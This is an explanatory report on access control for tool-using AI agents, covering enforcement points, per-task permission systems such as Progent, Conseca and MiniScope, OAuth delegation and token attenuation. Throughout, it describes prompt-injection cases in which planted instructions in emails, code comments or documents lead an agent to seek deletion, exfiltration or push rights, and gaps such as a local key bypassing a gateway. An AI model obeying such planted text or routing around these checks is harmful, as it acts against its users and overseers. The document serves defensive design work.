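Even an input rule doesn't control how much data a tool returns. For example, someone may have pasted a customer's phone number into an issue that the assistant is allowed to read. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore treats a tool's output as a separate level of least privilege, where software removes sensitive fields before the model receives the text.

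### Where to put the check

A narrow rule protects only the routes that pass through the place where software enforces it.

| Place | What it can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool gateway, between the agent and its tools | The name and inputs of each tool call | Anything the agent does without calling a tool through the gateway |
| Application | Which records or dates a call would touch | Mistakes in the application's own account of its calls |
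| Operating system | Files, programs and network connections | What a permitted connection is for |
| The resource itself | Every request that reaches it, by any route | The task behind the request |

Suppose the company puts a gateway in front of the hosting service's tools and blocks every call that deletes something. Alice's assistant also has a built-in command line, and her own key is in a file on the laptop, so the assistant can still delete a repository with one typed command that doesn't pass through the gateway. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this gap in the version of Progent that runs as a separate proxy. A second version does cover built-in tools, but a developer has to build it into the agent's code, so the company can use it only if it can change that code.

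An application has more information than a gateway about what a call means. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) uses this information to give agents permissions that combine a resource with an action, such as reading one month of a calendar. The application supplies a function that works out which permissions each call needs. If the assistant asks for events from 1 January to 15 February but has permission only for January, AC4A subtracts the permitted dates from the requested ones and refuses the call because 1 to 15 February remains. It can also show Alice the remainder so that she knows what permission to add.

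AC4A cannot check the application's function. If the function reports that a call reads only January when it also reads the first two weeks of February, the agent gets the extra two weeks of data. For agents that work through a browser, AC4A hides the parts of a page that the agent isn't allowed to see, but any part that its settings don't cover stays visible. A redesign of the page could therefore expose data that was previously hidden.

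The operating system can confine programs whose tool calls nobody checks. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, collect examples from big developers. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has no network access by default and can edit files only in its workspace. Anthropic argues that a sandbox has to restrict both files and the network, because an agent with unrestricted access to either can use it to get round the limit on the other. But if the assistant may connect to the hosting service at all, the operating system can't easily distinguish a connection that reads an issue from one that deletes a repository.

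The hosting service can determine this, and it checks requests from both the command line and the gateway. However, its only information about Alice's task is what the token contains. It therefore seems sensible to enforce limits that should always hold at the resource, which every request must reach, and limits that change with each task at the gateway.

Splitting rules this way creates a translation problem, which Zhou and Zhang regard as one of the main open questions. A policy may allow a report to go only to one approved recipient, and that restriction must still apply when another agent or tool sends the report. If the only control at that point is a network rule that allows connections to the mail server, nothing checks the recipient, and the report can go to anyone with an email address.

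An agent's permissions can also change after an action is approved but before it takes effect. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent whose approved order waits in a queue. Before the order goes out, conditions change and the agent's trading limit shrinks, but the program that sends queued orders still treats it as approved. Shajari's remedy is to give the agent's authority a new number whenever it changes and, just before an order takes effect, to reject it if it carries an old number. This worked in tests with a simulated broker, the only setting Shajari tried.

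### Deriving the grant from the task

Alice won't write a rule for every sentence she types, so researchers have tried several ways to produce the rules automatically. These methods differ mainly in whether they rely on the agent's plan, the user's request, or what the agent learns along the way.

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, start from the plan. The agent lists the calls it intends to make, and MiniScope looks up in the service's documentation which OAuth scopes permit each one. It then searches for the cheapest set of scopes that covers the whole plan, where the cost of a scope is the number of operations it permits. In symbols, x(v) is 1 if MiniScope picks scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and the program minimises

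Σ cost(v) · x(v)

on condition that at least one chosen scope permits each call in the plan.

Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can grant more access than necessary. Suppose the assistant has to make calls A and B. One scope permits A and two other operations, a second permits B and another two, and a third permits A, B and two others. Choosing call by call gives the first two scopes, which together permit six operations, while the third scope alone permits only four. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations fall under more than one branch of the scope hierarchy.

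MiniScope asks the user to approve any scope the agent doesn't yet have, and then checks each call. It guarantees a small grant for the plan, but a bad plan can still lead to a harmful grant. If a planted instruction adds "delete this email" to the plan, MiniScope will ask Alice for the smallest scope that permits deletion, and she has to notice that replying to an invitation shouldn't require permission to delete email.

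*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system that sets an agent's permissions separately for each request. A language model reads the user's request along with context that a developer has marked as trustworthy, such as the username, folder names and colleagues' email addresses. It writes a policy for that task, with a reason for each rule, and ordinary software enforces it. The model that writes the policy never reads the body of an email, so an instruction planted there can't change the policy.

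When the request was to answer urgent work emails, the policy let the agent send mail from Alice's address to addresses at her company, with "urgent" in the subject line, and barred it from deleting anything. Conseca writes these limits as text patterns, which are easy to get slightly wrong. A pattern for "@work.com" also accepts "eve@work.com.example.net" unless it requires the address to end after "work.com".

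The policy model can't read untrusted text, so it can't predict needs that arise from that text. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of a request to carry out the tasks in a manager's email. The policy has to be ready before anyone opens the email, so it must either allow a great deal or block most of what the manager wants.

Progent tries to solve this by letting the policy change. Applied to Alice's broken build, it might work like this:

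1. A language model reads her request and writes the first policy, which allows the assistant only to read the build log of one repository.
2. The log names a failing test. The model proposes a new policy that also allows reading the code.
3. A solver, a program that settles questions of logic exactly, compares the two policies. The new one permits calls that the old one didn't, so it is an expansion and needs approval.
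4. After approval, the assistant finds the faulty file. The model proposes to limit reading to that file's folder. The solver confirms that this only removes permissions, and Progent applies it at once.
5. A comment in the code contains a planted instruction to email the code to a stranger. The model falls for it and proposes to allow sending email. The solver reports another expansion, and whoever approves expansions can refuse.

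Progent applies a new policy without asking for approval only if the current policy already permits every call that the new one permits. So the agent's permissions can't grow unless someone or something approves the change, however badly the language model has been fooled.

AC4A leaves the choice of permissions to the user. She can pick resources and actions from a menu, or type "let it see my calendar for July" and review the permission a language model creates from that. In one mode, which Sharma and Grossman call YOLO, the model grants whatever permissions the agent was missing and the agent tries again. They describe this mode as not secure at all, apart from the log it leaves.

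### Attacks stopped, tasks lost and wrong scopes

| System | Test | Attacks | Legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo and ASB, two benchmarks with planted instructions | Success rate on AgentDojo: 39.9% without Progent, 1.0% with it. On ASB: 70.3% without, 3.9% with | About as many tasks completed as before |
| Conseca | 20 file and email tasks, five trials | Blocked one planted instruction in all tasks except one that called for obeying urgent emails | 12.0 tasks completed on average, against 14.0 with no policy |
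| MiniScope | Invented requests for ten real applications | Not measured | 1–6% more running time |
| AC4A | Case studies with a tic-tac-toe game and a flight booking | Shown by example | Shown by example |

Progent's results are the most impressive, but they don't test its guarantee. In the main experiments, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so the solver sorted the changes but stopped none. The fall in the attack success rate to 1.0% shows that GPT-4o, the model that wrote the policies, usually wrote good ones. Attacks succeeded only 2.5% of the time when the first policy was frozen for the whole task, and none succeeded when a careful human reviewed the first policy and each expansion.

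The researchers also let the agent use non-sensitive read-only tools in every AgentDojo task. The low attack rate is therefore good evidence that Progent can stop an agent from sending or changing the wrong thing, but much weaker evidence that it can narrow what an agent may read. On ASB, most of the successful attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, and the researchers doubt that a person could have told them apart.

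*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hand-written Progent policies are error-prone and that planted text may lead the update step to relax them. The solver answers the second objection well, provided reviewers consider each expansion carefully before approving it. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have few to read, but might still not read them carefully.

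The agent finished 14 of the 20 tasks with no policy and 12 with Conseca. Some of the loss came from Conseca blocking steps that the task didn't strictly need but this simple agent did, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary into it. A fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion did about as well, at 12.2, but it didn't block the instruction planted in an employee's email, which told the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Under a fixed policy that allowed no changes, the agent finished no tasks. The experiment can show that a policy for each task is workable, but 20 tasks and one planted email are too few to show much about how safe it is.

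*Beyond OAuth* reports that its own system, PAuth, which also derives permissions from the wording of a task, admitted every legitimate task in its benchmark and blocked every malicious call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that the wording can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may contain requests that go beyond what the user intended. It adds that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate these systems, and recommends that they count wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks stopped.

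Unlike the others, Zhu and colleagues measured how often a language model picks the wrong scopes. They gave five models the plan and the full list of scopes and asked for the smallest sufficient set. The three commercial models, among them GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched MiniScope's answer 70–83% of the time, and the two open models matched it 20–34% of the time. Some wrong answers were too narrow for the plan to work, and others were too broad. For plans that involved several applications, GPT-5's scopes permitted 12% more operations on average than MiniScope's, and Qwen3-30B's permitted more than twice as many.

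People also request too much access. Zhu and colleagues examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services and found six that requested more permissions than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permission for 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra operations included changing and deleting emails, though ChatGPT presented the connector as read-only.

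These comparisons treat MiniScope's own answer as the correct one, which is open to question. MiniScope ranks scopes by how many operations they permit and ignores how much data those operations reach. For example, Google Calendar has one scope for reading public events and another for reading events on calendars the user owns. Both permit the same operations, so MiniScope treats them as equivalent. A third scope, for reading events in general, permits fewer operations than the one for public events, so MiniScope ranks it as narrower. Most users would probably consider the public-events scope narrower.

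There may also be no single narrowest scope that is sufficient. Suppose one scope lets the assistant read issues and code, and another lets it read issues and customer tickets. The summary needs only the issues. Either scope is enough, neither contains the other, and the service offers nothing smaller. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) studies this problem in published scope tables and notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether their solution is unique. Counting operations won't settle a tie like this one, so somebody has to decide whether the code or the tickets are more sensitive.

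### Putting a price on access

Broad permissions are dangerous throughout a task, but an agent with narrow ones may be unable to finish it. Elastic least privilege, proposed by Parkinson and colleagues in October 2026, would let an agent exceed its small baseline of permissions for a price it can see before choosing a tool.

The price depends first on what the access can change. In their example, reading one repository has a weight of 1, writing to it 3 and administering it 9. It also depends on how close the agent is to a combination of abilities that the company has forbidden. In the example, the forbidden combination has three parts: text from strangers, private data, and a way to send information out or change something. If p is the share of those parts that the agent has already had in this session, the multiplier is

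1 / (1 − p)

| Parts of the forbidden combination | p | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| One of three | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| Two of three | 2/3 | 3 |
| All three | 1 | Infinite, so the system refuses |

The cost per minute is the multiplier times the total weight of the extra permissions, and it rises with each repeated request.

Suppose the assistant has to fix the build after reading public issues, which strangers can write. Those issues give it one part of the combination, so reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access to a public repository adds a second part, since anything the assistant writes there is published. Reading and writing together then use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. If the assistant asked for both at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would use 240 units. In the example, it reads for six minutes to find the fault, which uses 9 units,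 and only then asks for write access. The second request raises the rate slightly, to 14 units a minute, so six minutes of writing use 84. The whole repair uses 93 units, and the assistant has write access for six minutes instead of 20.

Extra permissions expire automatically, after at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. Each one also uses up part of a budget that refills slowly, and when the budget runs out, the system withdraws every permission above the baseline. In a second scenario, a planted instruction makes the agent request one private repository after another. It gets access to eight before its remaining budget is too small for a ninth. When it tries to publish what it has read, the ban on the full combination stops it, regardless of how much budget it has left.

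Parkinson and colleagues haven't tested this scheme in an experiment, and they chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism. They also concede that a budget limits exposure more than harm, because an agent can leak a file within seconds of opening it. The budget counts only permissions that the system itself has issued, so the assistant could use a key lying in a file on Alice's laptop without using any of the budget.

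JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed pricing intelligence staff's access with risk tokens in 2004. Later schemes relied on people to save their budget because heavy spenders could expect an audit. An agent doesn't fear an audit, so it may ignore the price. Some evidence on this comes from the tool-selection tests in which Parkinson and colleagues labelled each tool with its privilege and a cost from 1 to 10. The label alone reduced the early use of high-privilege tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. A label in the same format that gave the tool's response time didn't help, so the models were reacting to the content. But on most models, the privilege and cost label mainly delayed the high-privilege call until the other tools had each failed once.

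When the researchers combined the label with an instruction to prefer least privilege, seven of the eight models finished more scenarios without using a high-privilege tool. The best went from 18.8% to 51.1%. The agents had no budget, so the tests give little evidence of how an agent would behave if overspending could end its task.

### Should access follow the agent or the task?

Companies usually attach permissions to an account and leave them there. Bengio and colleagues advise developers of agents to "scope permissions to the current task rather than to a persistent agent identity." The companion report to the Singapore Consensus describes least privilege as one of the clearest areas of agreement about managing the risks of agents. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on the two documents.

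Limiting an agent's permissions to its current task removes the unused permissions that a long-lived identity accumulates from other jobs. The agent must then request any further access, and such a request is a warning sign when the task is as simple as writing a summary.

Access is hard to set narrowly because, as with the broken build, nobody knows at the start what the task will need. Zhou and Zhang list this first among the things that make access control for agents hard, because the agent often has to look around before it can finish its plan.

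Granting access in stages helps with this. Finding a fault mostly takes reading, and repairing it usually takes writing in one or two places, so the assistant can start with read access to a fairly wide area and receive write access once it can name the file. This works well when the code is public or of little interest to outsiders, but badly when the area includes private data, because reading is then the dangerous part. Write access also should not be granted on the assistant's diagnosis alone, because a planted comment could mislead it into placing the fault in the payment system, and it would then receive write access to the wrong repository.

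The company can use both kinds of scope together. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* combines a limit based on the agent's role, a classifier that picks the tools for the current task, and a list of tool combinations that no agent may have. If the classifier misreads Alice's request, the assistant may get the wrong tools, but only ones its role allows. Noyan's main argument for withholding the rest is that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however cleverly it reasons.

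## How can an agent act for a person without posing as that person?

Even a grant for a single task has to be in somebody's name. If Alice's assistant deletes a folder while fixing the build, the hosting service can record the deletion as Alice's, or as the assistant's work on her behalf. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the internet standard for trading one token for another, calls the first arrangement impersonation and the second delegation. With impersonation, the agent receives some of Alice's rights, and a service that gets its token can't distinguish it from her. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and everyone involved understands that it represents her.

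The two log entries might look like this:

```
Impersonation   09:14:07  user=alice                    delete  shop/old-tests  allowed
Delegation      09:14:07  user=alice  actor=agent-4417  delete  shop/old-tests  allowed
```

Only the second entry leads an investigator to the assistant. The first causes the same trouble as a shared password.

Jones and colleagues point out that a server can restrict an impersonating agent's scope, limit its time or let it act only once. A token that impersonates Alice to read one issue is less dangerous than a delegation token for all 50 of her repositories. Delegation adds a second name, the agent's, which lets the service apply separate rules to the agent.

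Impersonation can easily happen by accident. To obtain a new token under the standard, a program sends the authorization server a "subject token" that represents Alice and, optionally, an "actor token" that represents the assistant. Without the actor token, delegation is impossible and the new token names only Alice. Even when the program sends both, the standard lets the server decide whether the new token names both parties.

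### Two logins, one token

If Alice is at her desk, the assistant can get a token without a token exchange, using the same OAuth flow as for the issue summary. She logs in and approves the access in her browser, and the assistant authenticates separately when it trades the resulting temporary code for a token. These steps identify Alice as the person granting access and the assistant as the one that will use it. Someone who stole the code from her browser couldn't trade it for a token without the assistant's credential.

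Kasselman and colleagues recommend that Alice log in with something like a passkey, because a fake login page can't capture one. The assistant should use a short-lived credential rather than a permanent client secret.

The contents of a token that names both of them might look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "client_id": "agent-4417",
  "aud": "https://mcp.hosting.example",
  "scope": "code:read code:write logs:read",
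  "exp": 1796378400,
  "act": { "sub": "agent-4417" }
}
```

- `sub`, the subject, is the person the agent is working for.
- `client_id` is the program that requested the token.
- `aud`, the audience, is the service that should accept the token. Any other service should reject it.
- `scope` lists what the token allows, separated by spaces.
- `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, in this case 10:00 UTC on 4 December 2026.
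- `act`, the actor, is whoever is now acting for the subject.

Here `client_id` and `act` hold the same value, and many tokens have no `act` field. Kasselman and colleagues identify the agent by `client_id` and the user by `sub`, and require the hosting service to consider both when deciding whether to allow a request. The `act` field comes from the token exchange standard and is useful when the assistant passes work to another agent.

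The standard also defines a `may_act` field, which can go in Alice's own token to name the party allowed to act for her. The authorization server can then refuse any other party that presents a copy of that token and asks to act for her.

These fields help an investigator only if the service logs them. A service that receives the sample token but logs only `sub` still produces the first of the two log entries above.

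### Where three limits overlap

Once a request names both Alice and the assistant, the service can check what each of them may do. The usual rule is that the agent's effective authority should be the intersection of three sets:

E = U ∩ A ∩ T

U is what the user may do, A is what the agent may do for anyone, and T is what the task needs. For the broken build, the sets might be these:

| Operation | Alice may (U) | Assistant may (A) | Repair needs (T) | Result |
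|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Write code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read build logs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Change build settings | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Read issues | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Read customer records | No | Yes | No | Refused |
| Delete the repository | Yes | No | No | Refused |

Without the check on Alice, she could have the assistant change the build settings, which her employer doesn't let her change herself. Without the check on the task, the assistant could read issues it doesn't need. The check on the assistant makes no difference in this table, because the repair doesn't require deleting anything. It matters when T is wrong, for instance because a planted instruction has added "delete the repository" to the plan.

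The rule can stop legitimate work. If the fault is in the build settings, the assistant can't finish the repair for Alice and should ask someone who is allowed to change them.

An agent also needs different permissions at different steps of a task. *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Jia and Peng, 2026), a proposal that expired in August 2026, would have the agent add up the scopes for a whole job and ask the user once. In its example, an agent reads a document, updates it and then creates calendar events. The agent asks for permission to write documents, which includes reading them, and to write to the calendar. It can therefore change the document during all three steps, although it only needs to during the second.

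Jia and Peng recommend exchanging the token for a narrower one after each step. This protects against a thief who steals the newer token, but it protects less against an agent that has followed a planted instruction. Under the exchange standard, the old token normally stays valid, so the agent can keep using its wider permissions until that token expires or is revoked. Jia and Peng call for revocation only when the whole workflow ends. Revoking each old token as the agent replaces it would prevent the agent from using it again.

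### Several users at once

The intersection rule assumes one user. Suppose the assistant joins a team chat with Alice, who may read issues, code and security reports, and a contractor, who may read only issues and code. There are at least three candidates for U:

| Whose permissions count | What the assistant may read | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Anybody's in the chat | Issues, code, security reports | The contractor can ask for a security report and get it |
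| The person asking | Depends on who asks | The contractor can read the reply to Alice |
| Only what everybody shares | Issues, code | Alice gets no help with security reports while the contractor is there |

Using the asker's permissions seems right for opening files, but it doesn't keep one person's files out of the answers given to another. A security report that the assistant read for Alice may still be in the text the language model receives when the contractor asks the next question. One workable arrangement is to fetch data with the asker's token, keep each person's material in a separate conversation, and post in the shared chat only what everyone there is allowed to read. An access token with one `sub` field can support the fetching, but the company has to build the separate conversations and the check on shared posts.

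The relational framework in *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) has the same difficulty, though less obviously. It checks whether an agent may view a resource without considering whose request the agent is serving. Ibrahim and Li prove that whenever the system grants access, some human with access has delegated to that agent, directly or through other agents. But that human may be Alice when the request came from the contractor. A company could avoid this by running a separate agent for each user.

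### No user at all

If the assistant checks for outdated components every night with no user present, it may be acting for the company rather than for a person. Like the nightly copier, it can get a token using only its own credential. The intersection then becomes A ∩ T. Because no user's permissions limit the agent further, the company has reason to give it a narrower role than an agent that acts for users.

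A job that Alice schedules for three in the morning is harder, because the agent is working for her and she can't log in again. A refresh token can let the agent keep working without her. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a riskier method for programs inside a company. A program starting a scheduled job may request a token "as an impersonation on behalf of a specific user", whom it picks from information it has. As evidence, it may send a statement it signed itself, or even an unsigned one.

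The token service has to authenticate the program and check that it is allowed to have the token it requests, but the draft lets each company set the rules for that check. If the rules are loose, one compromised program could request tokens in the name of any employee. A safer rule would be to issue such a token only if the service finds a stored record that Alice scheduled the job.

Opinions differ on whether an agent may act on nobody's behalf. Ibrahim and Li require every agent to work under a user's delegation. South expects a single agent to switch between working for a user and working independently, and says that it needs its own credentials, permissions and audit trail for independent work. If every chain of delegation starts with a human, an investigator always has a person to ask. But for an agent that maintains a company's servers, that person may be an administrator who approved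 it two years ago and has not thought about it since.

### Two sub-agents down the line

Suppose the assistant gives part of the repair to a second agent, the diagnoser, which has to find the fault. The diagnoser then asks a third agent, the log reader, to search the build logs. Each should receive less authority than the one before:

| Party | Permissions |
|---|---|
| Alice | Read issues, read code, write code, read build logs, delete the repository |
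| Assistant | Read code, write code, read build logs |
| Diagnoser | Read code, read build logs |
| Log reader | Read build logs |

Each set contains the next:

P(Alice) ⊇ P(assistant) ⊇ P(diagnoser) ⊇ P(log reader)

This is attenuation, the rule that authority passed on may shrink and never grow. Token exchange can produce such a chain. The diagnoser sends the authorization server the token it received from the assistant, along with a token of its own, and gets back a narrower token that names it as the actor. The log reader does the same and ends up with a token containing these fields:

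```
"sub": "alice",
"scope": "logs:read",
"act": { "sub": "log-reader",
         "act": { "sub": "diagnoser",
                  "act": { "sub": "agent-4417" } } }
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and earlier actors are nested inside it, back to the assistant, so an investigator can read the whole chain from this token. The hosting service, however, must base its decision only on the current actor and the outer fields, such as `sub` and `scope`. Jones and colleagues treat earlier actors as information only. If the company has banned the diagnoser, the authorization server has to refuse the exchange, because the hosting service isn't supposed to reject the log reader because of an earlier actor.

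The token exchange standard also does not guarantee attenuation, the narrowing of permissions as they are delegated. It allows the server to issue a narrower token, but the server's policy determines whether it does. South lists chains of sub-agents "without clear scope attenuation mechanisms" among the unsolved problems of agent identity.

The easiest way to build the chain is for each agent to forward the assistant's token, but this is also the worst way, because all three then have permission to write code and the hosting service attributes everything to the assistant. That permission is particularly risky for the log reader. Build logs can contain error messages from outside components, so it is the agent most likely to read text written by strangers. Kasselman and colleagues call it an "anti-pattern" for a tool to forward an agent's token to the services behind it, because this makes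 theft easier and lets an attacker move from one system to the next. Tying the token to the assistant's private key prevents simple forwarding.

### Transaction tokens

A tool that looks like one service to an agent may consist of many small programs that call one another. If they pass the agent's access token around, a thief who finds it in a crash report can use it for a completely different request. Tulshibagwale and colleagues propose replacing it at the front door with a transaction token, which is good for one piece of work. Their sample covers an order for 100 Microsoft shares:

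1. The program at the front door receives the order with an ordinary access token. It sends both to the company's token service.
2. The service issues a signed transaction token. It contains the customer's identifier, a unique transaction number, the scope "trade.stocks", and the action, share and quantity. The sample expires after six minutes.
3. Each program checks the signature and the expiry time, and passes the token on exactly as it came.

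A program in the middle can't change 100 shares to 1,000, because the signature would no longer match. The transaction token's scope can't exceed that of the original access token, and the service must refuse the request if it can't determine the original scope. A program may ask for a replacement token with a narrower scope, but not a wider one.

A thief could still submit the same order a second time before the token expires. Programs can prevent this by recording the transaction numbers they have already handled, though Tulshibagwale and colleagues admit that this is difficult when several copies of a program share no memory.

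A transaction token usually starts with narrow permissions and keeps them unchanged, rather than losing some at each step. That suits a single tool call, whose details are known when it begins. It suits Alice's whole repair much less well, because its later steps aren't known at the start, so each call would need its own token. In August 2026 the transaction token draft had the consensus of the IETF's OAuth working group, which planned to submit it for approval in December. A proposed extension, *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026), adds one field for the agent and another for the person or system that set it to work. The second field is optional for an agent acting independently.

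### Tokens that any holder can narrow

Macaroons, a type of token introduced in 2014, let an agent narrow its own token without asking a server. They rely on a function H that combines a key and a message into a signature, and that nobody can run backwards. For the repair, it works like this:

1. The hosting service has a secret key K. It gives the assistant a token with the identifier n and the signature s₀ = H(K, n).
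2. The assistant adds the restriction "reading only" and computes s₁ = H(s₀, "reading only"). It gives the diagnoser the identifier, the restriction and s₁, but not s₀.
3. The diagnoser adds "build logs only" and computes s₂ = H(s₁, "build logs only"). It gives the log reader both restrictions and s₂.
4. The log reader presents all this to the hosting service, which starts from K, recomputes the signatures and checks that the last one matches. It then checks the request against every restriction.

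The log reader can add a third restriction, but it can't remove one, because that would require s₀ or s₁, and it can't compute either from s₂.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes "Delegation Capability Tokens" for agents, based on Macaroons or a similar format called Biscuits. In the paper's example, a token for a Google Drive server gives read-only access to one project folder.

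The holder of a Macaroon can only narrow the authority it received. In its basic form, though, a Macaroon doesn't identify the agents it has passed through, so a company would still need something like the `act` field for its logs. The service must also refuse a request if it doesn't understand every restriction in the Macaroon. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called CAPMAS that picks scopes by how well their meaning matches the task and then issues Macaroons. If CAPMAS picks too wide a scope at the start, the cryptography doesn't correct the mistake.

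Nested sets can also fail to limit total quantities. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent has permission to buy one item and delegates to two purchasing agents, each allowed to buy one. Together they can buy two without either exceeding its own limit. To prevent this, the system has to reserve the single purchase for one agent, in one indivisible step, before either can place an order. A retry after a lost connection can also buy a second item, unless both attempts carry the same identifier and the shop recognises it. This is harder to prevent with agents than with ordinary programs, because after a failure an agent may rewrite the order or switch to another tool, so the shop receives no repeated identifier.

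### Crossing into another organisation

The diagnoser may find that the fault lies in a supplier's component, and the assistant then needs the supplier's private bug reports. The supplier has its own authorization server, which doesn't accept tokens from Alice's company. A transaction token doesn't help either, because it is valid only within one trust domain. Kasselman and colleagues recommend a method called identity chaining:

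1. The assistant sends its current token to its own company's authorization server and receives a signed grant, addressed to the supplier's server.
2. It presents the grant to the supplier's server.
3. The supplier's server checks the signature, applies its own rules and issues an access token for the bug reports.

Alice's password and original token never reach the bug-report service. But the supplier must already trust grants from her company, and it needs a way to match "alice" to a person it knows.

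The process is shorter when all the authorization servers already trust the same login service, as they often do when one company subscribes to several online products. With the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, the assistant starts from the proof of Alice's login instead of an access token. It exchanges that proof for a grant, then exchanges the grant for an access token at the other product. Alice doesn't have to log in again, but she also loses a chance to notice something odd, so security depends more on the company's rules about which agents may access which products.

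Attenuation is hard to check across such a border. Inside the company, software can check that "logs:read" is among the permissions the assistant already has. But the supplier may call its scope "support-tier-2", and a program can't determine whether that is narrower unless somebody has written down how the two sets of names correspond.

The agent's name may also get lost as tokens pass between systems. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, observes that existing standards have no consistent way to represent the acting agent across grants, access tokens and transaction tokens. If the supplier's server copies only the user's name into its own token, what was delegation within Alice's company becomes impersonation in the supplier's systems. Sending the full chain of agents, however, shows the supplier how Alice's company organises its work. Kasselman and colleagues say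 that these exchanges should disclose only what the other side needs for its decision.

### Three proposals, and what each requires of a service

Researchers have proposed three broader designs for delegation, which differ in where they keep the limits on an agent.

| Proposal | Where the limits are | What the receiving service has to do |
|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues (2025) | In a delegation token added to OAuth | Trust the issuer, read the token and enforce it alongside its own rules |
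| Ibrahim and Li | In a central graph of who has delegated to whom | Let a checkpoint intercept every request and consult the graph |
| Tomašev and colleagues | In tokens that each agent can restrict, and in agreements between agents | Check every added restriction, and support extensions to today's protocols |

South and colleagues made their proposal separately from the OpenID Foundation paper. According to Ibrahim and Li, it extends OAuth with an explicit token for delegation to an agent, so companies can keep their existing login systems. Of the proposals, it probably requires the least change to a service that already uses OAuth. Ibrahim and Li object that a token's contents are fixed once it is issued, so they can't reflect a change in circumstances. This is true when the service reads the token itself, but OAuth also lets the service make an extra call to the authorization server to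 check the token's current status. Kasselman and colleagues support this method.

Ibrahim and Li store delegation as facts in a graph. An agent can open a document only if it has an active session in the right part of the organisation and a chain of valid delegations from a person who may open that document. In their example, a planning agent gives one sub-agent access to documents and another access to the code. The first sub-agent opens a design document containing a planted instruction to push the repository to production. The sub-agent may well treat the instruction as legitimate, but the checkpoint blocks the push because the sub-agent has no delegation for the repository.

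The published definitions don't by themselves limit a sub-agent to reading, because they use a single kind of delegation link for both reading and writing. If Alice can view and edit a folder, something else, such as an extra condition on the link, has to keep her sub-agent from editing it.

Ibrahim and Li proved that adding agents to the graph never changes what people may do, and they measured how much it slows permission checks. On artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds, even with about 786,000 stored relations. The average check in the largest test took 2.2 times as long as without agents, because a minority of checks were much slower. They didn't test the system against attacks. The system depends on a central authority that every agent can reach and on checkpoints that no agent can bypass. A company can arrange that for its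 own systems, but hardly for a supplier's.

Tomašev and colleagues are concerned with responsibility as well as access. They want an agent that delegates a task to pass on only the permissions needed for that task, and they suggest "meta-permissions" to govern which permissions it may grant. An agent that is competent to edit code may still be a poor judge of which other agents to trust with it.

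Tomašev and colleagues argue that current protocols can't support this, and that MCP gives a caller either full use of a tool or none. The claim about MCP is too strong for servers that apply its optional authorization rules, which use scopes. But the server defines those scopes, and an agent has no standard way to pass on permissions narrower than any of them. Tomašev and colleagues propose filling this gap with the restricted tokens described above, while the service continues to manage its own access permissions directly.

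One proposal for long chains of delegation is to add "liability firebreaks". These are agreed points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, or stop and get fresh authority from the human who started it. Software can stop by itself, but it can accept liability only if a company or an insurer has agreed to pay for the agent's mistakes, so this option needs contracts between organisations as well as new fields in a protocol.

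## How is an agent's access approved, withdrawn and traced?

When an agent has to ask a person for new authority, the strength of the safeguard depends on how carefully that person reviews the request. Some agents ask very often. Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, originally asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts.

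### What a 93% approval rate shows

Parkinson and colleagues cite the figure to argue that people tend to approve broad access so that they can get on with their work. They may be right, but the figure alone isn't enough evidence, because an approval rate doesn't measure how many of the dangerous prompts people reject. Suppose Alice's assistant sends her 1,000 prompts, 20 of which would do damage if approved. If she rejects those 20, plus 50 others because she would prefer a different approach, her approval rate is 93%. It is also 93% if she rejects 70 harmless prompts and approves all 20 dangerous ones.

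Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a newer approval rate of 97% and a test of how often people refuse dangerous commands. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study, and partway through each session one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

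The testers had no code of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than Alice would be with her employer's repository. Anthropic also published the study to support replacing most prompts with an automated check it had built. But low stakes don't easily explain why the testers got worse as a session went on, because the stakes stayed the same.

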